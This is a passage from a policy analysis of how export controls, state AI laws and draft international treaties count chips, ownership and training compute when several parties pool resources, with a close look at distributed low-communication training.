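| Listed owners of a foreign company | Their total | Covered by the 50% rule? | Single listed majority owner? |
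|---|---|---|---|
| One with 51% | 51% | Yes | Yes |
| Three with 30% each | 90% | Yes | No |
| Two, with 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| One with 30% | 30% | No | No |
| One with 49% and a contract to manage the company | 49% | No | No |

Three listed owners with 30% each therefore trigger restrictions on a company just as one with 51% would, even if they are rivals who never vote together. Having several listed owners can also lead to stricter treatment than having one. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the toughest restrictions on any listed owner apply to the whole company, even if that owner has the smallest stake.

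The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed party owns half of a holding company that owns half of a chip buyer, the rule covers both companies, although the listed party's share of the buyer's profits would be only 25%.

The last row of the table shows the rule's limits. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so a listed party that owns less than 50% of a company does not trigger it, even with board seats or management rights. The rule also excludes American companies, whoever owns them. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot find out the size of its stake must resolve the question or apply for a licence.

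If A, B and C own a joint company in proportion to their chips, whether the rule covers it depends on which members are listed. A's 40% is not enough on its own to bring the company under the rule. If B and C are listed, their combined 60% is enough, and A shares in the consequences.

The rule had been in effect for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export controls on rare earth minerals. The truce has since been extended, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. It will then take effect again unless BIS acts. The Treasury's separate 50% rule for parties under financial sanctions remains in force.

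### Shared control without shared ownership

There is a good case for regulating the company rather than the model. A regulator that supervises a whole company can reach models that a compute threshold misses, such as distilled ones. Many safeguards also apply across a company rather than to a single model, such as protecting servers, reporting accidents and listening to worried employees. Revenue and ownership are easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts and registers of shareholders. A revenue test also spares small developers.

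The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches. They regulate the company, but only after it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law then protects whistleblowers and requires covered developers to disclose their safety practices. A very large company that stays below the threshold has none of these duties, so these laws still have the weaknesses of using compute as a proxy.

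Pools raise a further problem because a contract can divide control over a model without any member buying a share in another. Suppose A, B and C are companies with revenues of $200 million each, and they keep their agreement on who stores the weights and who must consent to new uses. Their combined revenue is $600 million, but none is large alone. They would also have no stakes in each other to add under the 50% rule.

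Although A and B jointly control a frontier model, they are not affiliates, even under a definition of control that covers contracts. American securities law defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "by contract, or otherwise". An agreement that let A run B would meet this definition. The pool's agreement does not, because it gives A power over one model and leaves B's managers in charge of B.

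Legislators could close this gap by treating parties that agree to train one model as a single developer. Securities law similarly counts investors who agree to act together in buying or voting shares as one owner under its rules for disclosing large stakes. Legislators would need to exempt ordinary suppliers, or every cloud company would be grouped with its customers. They could also consider who directed the conduct in question, as courts have done for multinational peacekeeping forces.

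### Remote access to chips

Chip controls based on ownership had a similar gap, which Chinese companies used on a large scale. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover renting, so companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

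The new BIS rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for such companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

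#### Adding up linked data centres

This rule comes closer than the others to counting a pool's chips together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS measures the threshold across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". Under this description, the sites do not need a common owner.

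Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s from each of three allies, A, B and C. Each ally provides about 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the three clusters work as one, the total is 14.3 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. If the clusters are unconnected and the company runs an unrelated job on each, the requirement does not apply.

The method for counting several customers is less clear. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) in the same data centre. Katten describes a threshold for compute provided to "a" company from a restricted country, which none of the three would exceed if counted separately. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that such "companies" receive at the centre, which would give a total of 23.8 million TPP. A group of customers would have reason to prefer Katten's reading.

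The threshold also measures the rate of computation, with no limit on how long a customer can keep computing. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. A customer just below the American threshold could therefore reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year, though reaching 10^26 would take more than a decade.

#### Who needs the licence

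Companies that hold the chips are responsible for how they are used, as are those that sell them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts serving a restricted company with chips it already has. A, which has custody of its own cluster, could therefore need a licence years after buying the chips. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, such as a permitted customer that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers have to ask data centres who owns or controls their customers, and a refusal to answer is a reason to presume a violation.

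The main exception is for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shop's recommendations. Operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The headquarters test suits an ordinary company better than a pool. A joint company in a permitted country might have one Chinese owner with 40% and two other owners with smaller stakes. With no majority owner, it may have no ultimate parent, and it is uncertain whether the licence requirement would apply. BIS expects suppliers to investigate such a stake, but knowing about it does not settle whether they need a licence. The rule also refers to companies, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a government ministry such as D's.

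An older BIS rule already requires a licence when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the total compute. This threshold measures use of the machines instead of shares in a company, so a contract could not conceal that use. But a restricted company can stay below half by renting from a very large data centre, so a fixed limit in TPP is a useful addition.

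#### Whether BIS has the power

The new rule may not last in its present form. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS maintains that the 2023 restriction already covered rented chips, which would make some past rentals violations. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards.

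## Draft treaties on superintelligence: counting chips in a cluster

The American rule on remote access adds linked data centres together, but it applies only above about 750 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold of 16. Its draft treaty requires states to declare and monitor every group of AI chips above that threshold, whoever owns them. It also bans training that uses more than a set total of computing power, which A, B and C would each exceed alone.

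The authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects *superintelligence* built with present methods to cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, would run the agreement.

The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, but their 15 articles define clusters, training and assistance in enough detail that the definitions can be tested on a pool. A sister version with some different definitions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

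### Three limits on training

The agreement has three limits on the total compute of a training run. *Article IV* on the book's website contains the same numbers. The last two columns show how long C's 1,700 chips and the whole pool would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | FLOP | Effect | C alone | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | 4 hours | 56 minutes |
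| Post-training threshold | 10^23 | Ban on further training of a finished model | 41 hours | 9 hours |
| Strict threshold | 10^24 | Ban on all training | 17 days | 4 days |

*Post-training is* any training after a model's main training phase. Any new training of a model that predates the agreement also counts. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them openly, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can try to stop large modifications. If the allies' joint model were one of these older models, B could train it further on its own chips for only about 25 hours.

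The agreement defines a *training run* as any process that optimises a model's parameters, without mentioning owners or sites. The allies' joint run therefore has a single total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, as it does under the EU's AI Act. An 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so the allies could not halve their total by using less precise numbers.

The two systems differ if the allies train separate models and merge them. Suppose each of the three trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and they average the weights. The European Commission would add the three totals. Under the MIRI draft, each run is below the ban's threshold, and averaging weights is arguably not a training run, so the allies could end up with a model that took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to make. Inspectors would have a chance to stop this, because each run needs their approval and may use only techniques on an approved list.

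### What makes a group of chips a cluster

The agreement requires states to monitor every *covered chip cluster*, which it defines as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together.

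#### The same place

Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them and they have different owners. One example in the agreement is three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Three unrelated tenants of a data centre could each own one of those servers, and together they would have a covered cluster that none of them has alone. The agreement does not specify a distance, so it is unclear whether two buildings on one campus count as the same place.

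#### Fast links

The second condition covers chips that could work together, even if they never do. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres, to keep ordinary owners from meeting the condition by accident. The threshold applies to the combined speed of all the links. If three sites have a 10-gigabit-per-second link between each pair, the total is 30 gigabits per second, and the sites count as one cluster although no single link is fast enough.

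#### Shared work

The third condition has no minimum speed or distance, so it matters most for a pool with distant sites and slow links. It also applies to chips that run a finished model together, because the definition refers to "workloads", not only training. It is the hardest of the three to check because an inspector can see a building and measure a cable, but needs the operators' records or monitoring equipment on the chips to learn what distant machines are doing together.

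#### "Any set of AI chips"

A literal reading of this phrase makes the three conditions pointless. Any 17 H100s in the world are a set, even if they belong to 17 strangers, so every chip would be part of some covered cluster. This can't be the intended meaning, because Article V allows smaller groups of chips to remain unmonitored as long as nobody combines or networks them.

The phrase probably requires some connection between the chips, and a common owner is the obvious candidate. On that reading, a company with ten H100s in each of two unconnected offices would have a covered cluster. The definition would then count chips by owner, although it otherwise ignores ownership. Drafters who reuse the definition should either specify the connection or delete the phrase.

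#### Memory

The book website's *Article II* measures a cluster only by its computing capacity. The MIRI report also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s in one room are therefore a covered cluster in the report, while the website's version would allow 16. The memory test is meant to hinder secret training spread over many small sites.

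### Moving chips into monitored facilities

Each state has 120 days to find all the covered clusters in its jurisdiction and bring them into facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. A state may not break up a cluster to get below the limit or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Moving chips later requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval.

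Consolidation affects who holds the chips more than who owns them. A large data centre can stay where it is, in private hands, if its operator admits inspectors and installs monitoring equipment. The authorities may move a smaller cluster into a bigger facility, and the owner would then use the chips remotely, as cloud customers do.

The 120-day deadline is unrealistic by Scher and colleagues' own estimates. In an appendix, they expect states to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth day, but clusters of between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. Most states would therefore miss the deadline even if they acted in good faith, and it would be hard to tell them apart from a state that was hiding chips.

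### Why pooling matters less under a low limit

All the allies' sites are far above the limit for clusters. The smallest, C's, has 1,700 chips, more than 100 times the limit. Each ally's share of the joint run would also break the training ban on its own. A's share is 9.2 times the permitted total, B's is 8.6 times and C's is 5.2 times. The allies could not comply by reporting their shares separately, so the inspectorate has little need to decide whether the three projects are really one.

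Pooling matters again when the members are much smaller. About 325 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A pool could reach that total with 21 sites of 16 chips each, none of which would be a covered cluster alone. If the links between sites are slow, only the condition about shared work would bring them under the agreement. The inspectorate would also have to discover the connection without having monitored any of the sites.

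#### What the low limit costs

Members of the allies' pool would face far more intrusion than under the EU's AI Act. They would have to show the inspectorate their training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, so even a modest joint project among American allies would need China's consent. The inspectorate could also demand copies of the model during training.

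The chips remain under permanent observation, which could include cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors. If the inspectorate cannot verify what a cluster is doing, its operator must switch it off. Scher and colleagues allow less invasive methods at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, but they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair.

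A limit of 16 also affects people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The authors accept that monitoring could leak secrets and give authoritarian governments new powers. They consider these risks acceptable because they think the current race could end in extinction. A government that thinks this very unlikely would have good reason to want a higher limit, and would then have to deal with pools.

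### The argument over 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to match the limits on training. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the monitored threshold, and two years to reach 10^24, the banned total. (With the 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation assumed for A, B and C, they would take 18 days and five years.) An owner just below the cluster limit could therefore reach the monitored threshold in secret, but reaching the banned total would be impractical.

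The authors also wanted to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small groups of chips are difficult to find. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nevertheless mentions that the inspectorate might have to reduce the limit to eight.

One critic of the agreement considers its limit of 16 H100s too low. The critic calculated that a cluster of that size would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest recent training runs, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those runs have not caused a catastrophe, so the critic would allow unmonitored clusters of about 64 H100s. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, a 64-chip cluster would still need about 50 years to match those runs.

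Much of this disagreement is about what the treaty should prevent. The critic wants to delay models like today's largest, but the agreement bans training that uses as little as 1/500 of their computing power. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that total in six months.

The critic's allowance for better algorithms is also small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling to a third each year. At that pace, algorithms would become ten times more efficient in just over two years, not 50. This is why the agreement bans research into more efficient training, and a limit of 64 would be safe only if that ban worked very well. If the ban failed completely, a limit of 16 would also soon be too high. It would have to fall to about five after the first year and two after the second.

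### Higher limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which contain thresholds. These four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing rate into numbers of H100s. "Regulated" means the activity needs a licence or monitoring.

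| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Computing rate banned above | Computing rate regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10,100 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 101,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

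Pooling matters most under the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would allow each ally's separate run but ban the joint one. A treaty with this limit would need a very clear rule for deciding when several projects count as one.

Under the other two proposals, the joint run is above the threshold for regulated training and the separate runs are below it. That difference matters less because each of the three allies has enough chips to be covered by the lower limits on computing rate, so a regulator would already know about each site before the allies connected them.

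The upper limits on computing rate slow down anyone who tries to break the training ban. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit of 10,100 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the banned total of 10^27 FLOP. The allies' 7,500 chips are below this limit, but a fourth ally with 2,700 would take the pool above it. If a regulator counted each site separately, three sites at the limit could work together and reach the banned total in less than three years. These proposals therefore depend on a rule for linked sites much more than the MIRI draft does.

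### Finding chips by owner or by place

The MIRI draft counts chips mainly by where they are and how they are connected, but it may be easier to find out who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures on the 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted worldwide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
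| Attributed to China, owner not identified | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

The first three rows add up to the total, apart from rounding. The last row overlaps with them, since a chip can have both a known owner and a known location.

The gap between 78% and 15% exaggerates the advantage of counting by owner. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, while a government could search more widely and demand answers. But part of the gap would remain, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket,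 and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. A's site would draw about 3 megawatts, and B's and C's even less, so satellites could easily miss all three. In the larger version of the example, A's site with 15,000 chips and B's with 14,000 would be visible, but C's with 8,500 would be slightly too small to detect reliably.

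Sales records would lead an inspector to all three allies at either size, but they would not show whether the allies had connected their clusters. A count based only on ownership would again produce three separate numbers. It could also attribute to a state the chips its companies keep abroad, which the state can't inspect without the host's help. Chips are therefore better counted by location and connections, though ownership is the better way to find them.

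Scher and colleagues' enforcement plan would use sales records and compulsory declarations to locate clusters, and inspectors to confirm them. Each state must submit a register of its chips that lists their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, but it need not name their owners or users. Adding owners and users would make the register easier to compare with sales records and would show when one party had spread its work over several hosts.

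Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even a combined search might leave around a million chips unaccounted for. On MIRI's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the training ban in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100s for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody is likely to find clusters of 17 chips from the air, so enforcing the MIRI limit would depend on records, inspections and whistleblowers.

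### When one state hosts another's chips

Article V makes each state responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction". The agreement does not define this term. In international law, a state has jurisdiction over its territory and, to a lesser extent, over its citizens and companies abroad. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the authors had this wider sense in mind. More than one state may therefore have to answer for the same project, as in these arrangements:

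| Arrangement | Who declares the chips | Who answers for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| A hosts chips that B's government owns and uses | A | B, and A if a company there operates the chips |
| A hosts chips that a company from B rents | A | A, and probably B |
| A, B and C each host part of a joint run | Each for its own site | All three |
| D has not joined and rents chips in A | A | A |

This overlap is useful when allies pool their resources. Under California's law, the allies' joint model might have no developer, but here all three take part in a run above the banned threshold. On a natural reading each is in breach, so the inspectorate doesn't need to choose a lead member or find out who controls the model.

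Article I allows only members of the agreement to "own or operate" potentially dangerous chips. But in their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues expect non-member states to be able to rent monitored chips in member states over the internet. It is unclear why renting would not count as operating. The authors suggest that the coalition could ban these rentals later, or stop outsiders from querying its models.

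If D only queries an older model on A's servers, nobody has to report anything, because the agreement limits training and does not restrict most uses of existing models. Other drafters have proposed banning the development, possession and use of models above a limit. Under such a ban, D would be responsible for its own use even if it had no chips.

Ownership can also matter when a state leaves the agreement. A departing state must remove all covered clusters from its territory or destroy them under supervision. If A left, it would have to do this to B's chips there too, although B had done nothing wrong. If B left instead, this rule would not cover its chips in A, which are outside its territory, but Article I would no longer allow B to own them. The allies would be wise to agree in advance on who takes over the chips and who pays for them.

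### Duties not to assist

The ban on dangerous research uses a different attribution rule. Article VIII prohibits states from conducting banned research or helping others with it. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, teaching, publishing, providing chips and arranging collaboration.

This list is meant for projects that cross borders. The paper's example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country must stop the part within its reach, even though none of them hosts the whole project. The same rule would apply to a pool in which A provided the chips, B the money and C the researchers. No one would have to measure their shares or decide which of them controlled the pool.

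According to MIRI's post on countries outside the agreement, these duties "travel with people and organizations". A researcher who moved to a non-member state would still be forbidden to do the research there. But the treaty binds only states, so each member would first have to pass a law that applied to its citizens abroad. It would also need some way to arrest or punish anyone who broke that law.

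The duty has two gaps that matter for pools. First, it applies to prohibited research, but the article on training runs has no similar list of forbidden help, so an ally that only paid for an illegal run in another country might escape responsibility. Second, the draft does not specify whether a helper has to know what it is supporting. Without a knowledge requirement, a cloud company could put its government in breach by renting chips to a customer who lied. If the requirement were too strict, governments could avoid responsibility by not asking what they were supporting.

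Connecting the allies' clusters might count as restricted research. *Article VIII* on the book's website restricts research on all "distributed or decentralized training methods". The MIRI report restricts only research on methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities or that are designed to evade the limits on training. A, B and C could argue that their method is harmless because they have declared all three sites, but the same method might also work for someone with many undeclared sites.

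## One training run across separate sites

MIRI's draft agreement counts distant chips as one cluster if fast links join them. This test suits ordinary training, which is impractical over slow links. But since 2023, developers have trained single models across sites that exchange data only after many training steps, over ordinary internet connections. If A, B and C trained their joint model this way, a rule based only on link speed would count their clusters separately.

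### Why ordinary training needs fast links

During training, chips process a batch of data and calculate a *gradient*, a list of small corrections with one entry for each parameter. When many chips share the work, each handles part of the batch, and they have to average their gradients before starting the next batch. In a single data centre, they can do this several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

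The allies' model has 250 billion parameters, so its gradient is 4 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) mentions that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of 63 million tokens. At that batch size, the allies would process their 15.4 trillion tokens in about 244,000 steps, or one every 32 seconds over a 90-day run. Sending the gradient at 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) would take 160 seconds. If the chips waited for each exchange, the run would last about 18 months.

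Companies can install much faster links. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes both and analyses a much larger hypothetical run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each link would carry 6 million Gbit/s, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A connection test would easily include such a project.

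### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind published *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. It trains this copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the other sites.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange and sends out this accumulated change.
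4. The sites, or a central server, average the changes and use the result to update the shared model. Every site then continues from the new version.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and after 100 steps it is 0.56 at site A, 0.53 at site B and 0.50 at site C. The average change is +0.03, so plain averaging gives 0.53. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding momentum produces much better models than plain averaging. If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps instead of every step, they send one five-hundredth of the data.

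*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out the similarity between this method and model merging. The European Commission already adds up the compute behind merged weights. The case for a single total is even stronger here, because the sites combine their copies hundreds or thousands of times and each site builds on the others' work.

The method also affects custody, because B and C would each hold a complete copy of the model during training. A could have sole custody afterwards only if they deleted their copies. An agreement that gives one member the weights therefore needs a rule about these copies, and A may find it hard to check that its allies have followed the rule. The company Pluralis Research uses a different method, which splits the parameters between sites so that no site needs the whole model.

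### From INTELLECT-1 to the runs of 2026

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters and eight groups of chips, which typically exchanged their changes to the model every 500 steps. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Up to 14 sites on three continents took part at once and exchanged changes every 100 steps. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, but the MIRI draft would have required approval for the run.

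By the end of 2025, the largest completed runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They included the runs that trained Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model. By the Commission's formula, training that model takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens of data, so it would need about 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

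Google's published runs show a big company using the method between its own data centres, though they are not larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In the accompanying paper, the longest run of a 5-billion-parameter model used a trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

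Google's version no longer requires all the sites to exchange changes at once. A central server combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site can drop out after a fault and rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without the failed chips. The method can also combine old and new chips and use idle ones. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to adopt it, so a regulator shouldn't treat its use as a sign that someone is trying to avoid a threshold.

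This flexibility makes it harder to count chips. In one experiment, the researchers began with four groups and at times added as many as 12 more. The number of chips in use would therefore depend on the day they were counted, but the total compute used to train the model would not.

In its 2025 INTELLECT-2 project, Prime Intellect distributed a later phase of training. More than 800 machines generated answers to problems, and other machines used the scored answers to update the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the weights, so a rule that counted only the sites updating the weights would miss about 80% of the compute. The company returned to a centralised setup for the project's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

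### Efficiency and scale

When training sites exchange updates infrequently, their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the process is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Epoch AI cites research from 2025 in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It estimates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as one site for the same performance. On the same trend, using three sites has the effect of reducing compute by a factor of about 1.24, so the allies' 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

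Longer intervals between exchanges can also reduce quality. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts text, in a small language model trained on two machines. Perplexity was 3.6% higher than with ordinary training when exchanges happened every 128 steps, and 6.6% higher when they happened every 512. With four machines, exchanges every 128 steps produced a slightly better model than ordinary training did, so some of these differences may be noise.

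Google's results are more favourable. Douillard gives an average benchmark score of 64.1% for the distributed method and 64.4% for ordinary training. In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no consistent loss in performance between two and eight groups and a slight loss at 16, and the distributed model caught up with the ordinary one as both trained on more data. Google was testing its own method, on models far smaller than the allies' 250-billion-parameter model. For three sites, though, even Epoch AI's less favourable figure leaves the joint model well above the EU threshold.

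Estimates of how far the method can scale depend on who uses it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large cloud companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. For communities, Epoch AI considers runs at the scale of the most advanced models technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips for one this decade. It looked at two precedents:

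| Precedent | Possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak | 2 × 10^25 |
| An AI network as expensive as Bitcoin's infrastructure, about $30 billion | 3 × 10^27 |

Community runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI calculates that community runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it expects the supply of available chips to slow their growth before then.

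That limit matters much less for a pool of states, which may already own large clusters or be able to pay for them. A, B and C have only three sites to coordinate, and their 7,500 chips could produce nearly 40 times the compute of the largest community run completed by the end of 2025. No published run shows that the method works at this scale, but the allies could try it without recruiting volunteers.

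### A 25 Gbit/s test

The average rate at which a site must send data is

R = P · b / T

P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits sent for each one, and T is the number of seconds from one exchange to the next. For INTELLECT-1, P was 10 billion and b was 8. The sites trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes, so T was 2,700 seconds. R is therefore 80 billion bits divided by 2,700 seconds, or about 0.03 Gbit/s.

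| Run | Time between exchanges | Average rate per site, each way |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, every 100 steps | 45 minutes | 0.03 Gbit/s |
| Allies' model, every step | 32 seconds | 126 Gbit/s |
| Allies' model, every 100 steps | 53 minutes | 1.3 Gbit/s |

INTELLECT-1's average rate was about one eight-hundredth of 25 Gbit/s. Even if its sites had sent all their data within the seven minutes, each would have needed about 0.19 Gbit/s. The MIRI draft adds up all the links, but even by that method, 14 sites sending and receiving at the average rate total less than 1 Gbit/s.

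The allies' model is 25 times larger. If the sites exchanged data after every step, each site would need five times the test speed. If they exchanged data every 100 steps, the traffic of all three sites in both directions would total about 7.5 Gbit/s. Similarly, in Douillard's simulated runs at eight data centres, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s and the distributed method needed 0.84 Gbit/s.

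These figures are the traffic that a run requires. The MIRI test measures what the links can carry, so it would still include the allies' data centres if they already had fast connections for other purposes. Lowering the limit to 1 Gbit/s would not solve the problem, because the test would then include many unrelated computers with good internet connections, and the limit would still be far above INTELLECT-1's average rate.

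### Connection, purpose or model

A rule can instead test for a common purpose or a common model. The common-purpose test covers sites that work together on one project, and the common-model test covers all sites whose computation contributes to the same weights. The table applies these two tests and the connection test to four arrangements among A, B and C.

| Arrangement | Fast connection | Common purpose | Common model |
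|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with slow links | No | Yes | Yes |
| One model, with dedicated fibre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three models for one research programme, no links | No | Yes | No |
| Unrelated work, with dedicated fibre | Yes | No | No |

The common-model test works best for a limit on training compute because it includes the joint run at any link speed and leaves out unrelated work. A common-purpose test is broader and suits a rule about dangerous research, where three separate experiments may serve one programme. Its boundary is harder to draw because allies often have general agreements to cooperate on AI, so drafters would need to say how specific the shared project must be.

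Both tests require evidence of what the chips are doing, as do the MIRI draft's condition about shared work and the American rule on linked data centres. A common model exists only once a run has begun, so before then the evidence consists of plans and contracts.

The connection test can still help identify sites to inspect. A treaty could require members to declare every joint run, whether or not a fast link connects the sites, and to count the run's compute by model. It could also treat a fast link between large sites as grounds for asking questions.

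### How verification researchers respond

Baker and colleagues define a cluster as large-scale if it has the power of thousands of advanced AI chips, "even if the chips are distributed over many locations", so distance and link speed make no difference. A footnote adds that a single entity must control the chips, which avoids the problem with the MIRI draft's phrase "any set of AI chips".

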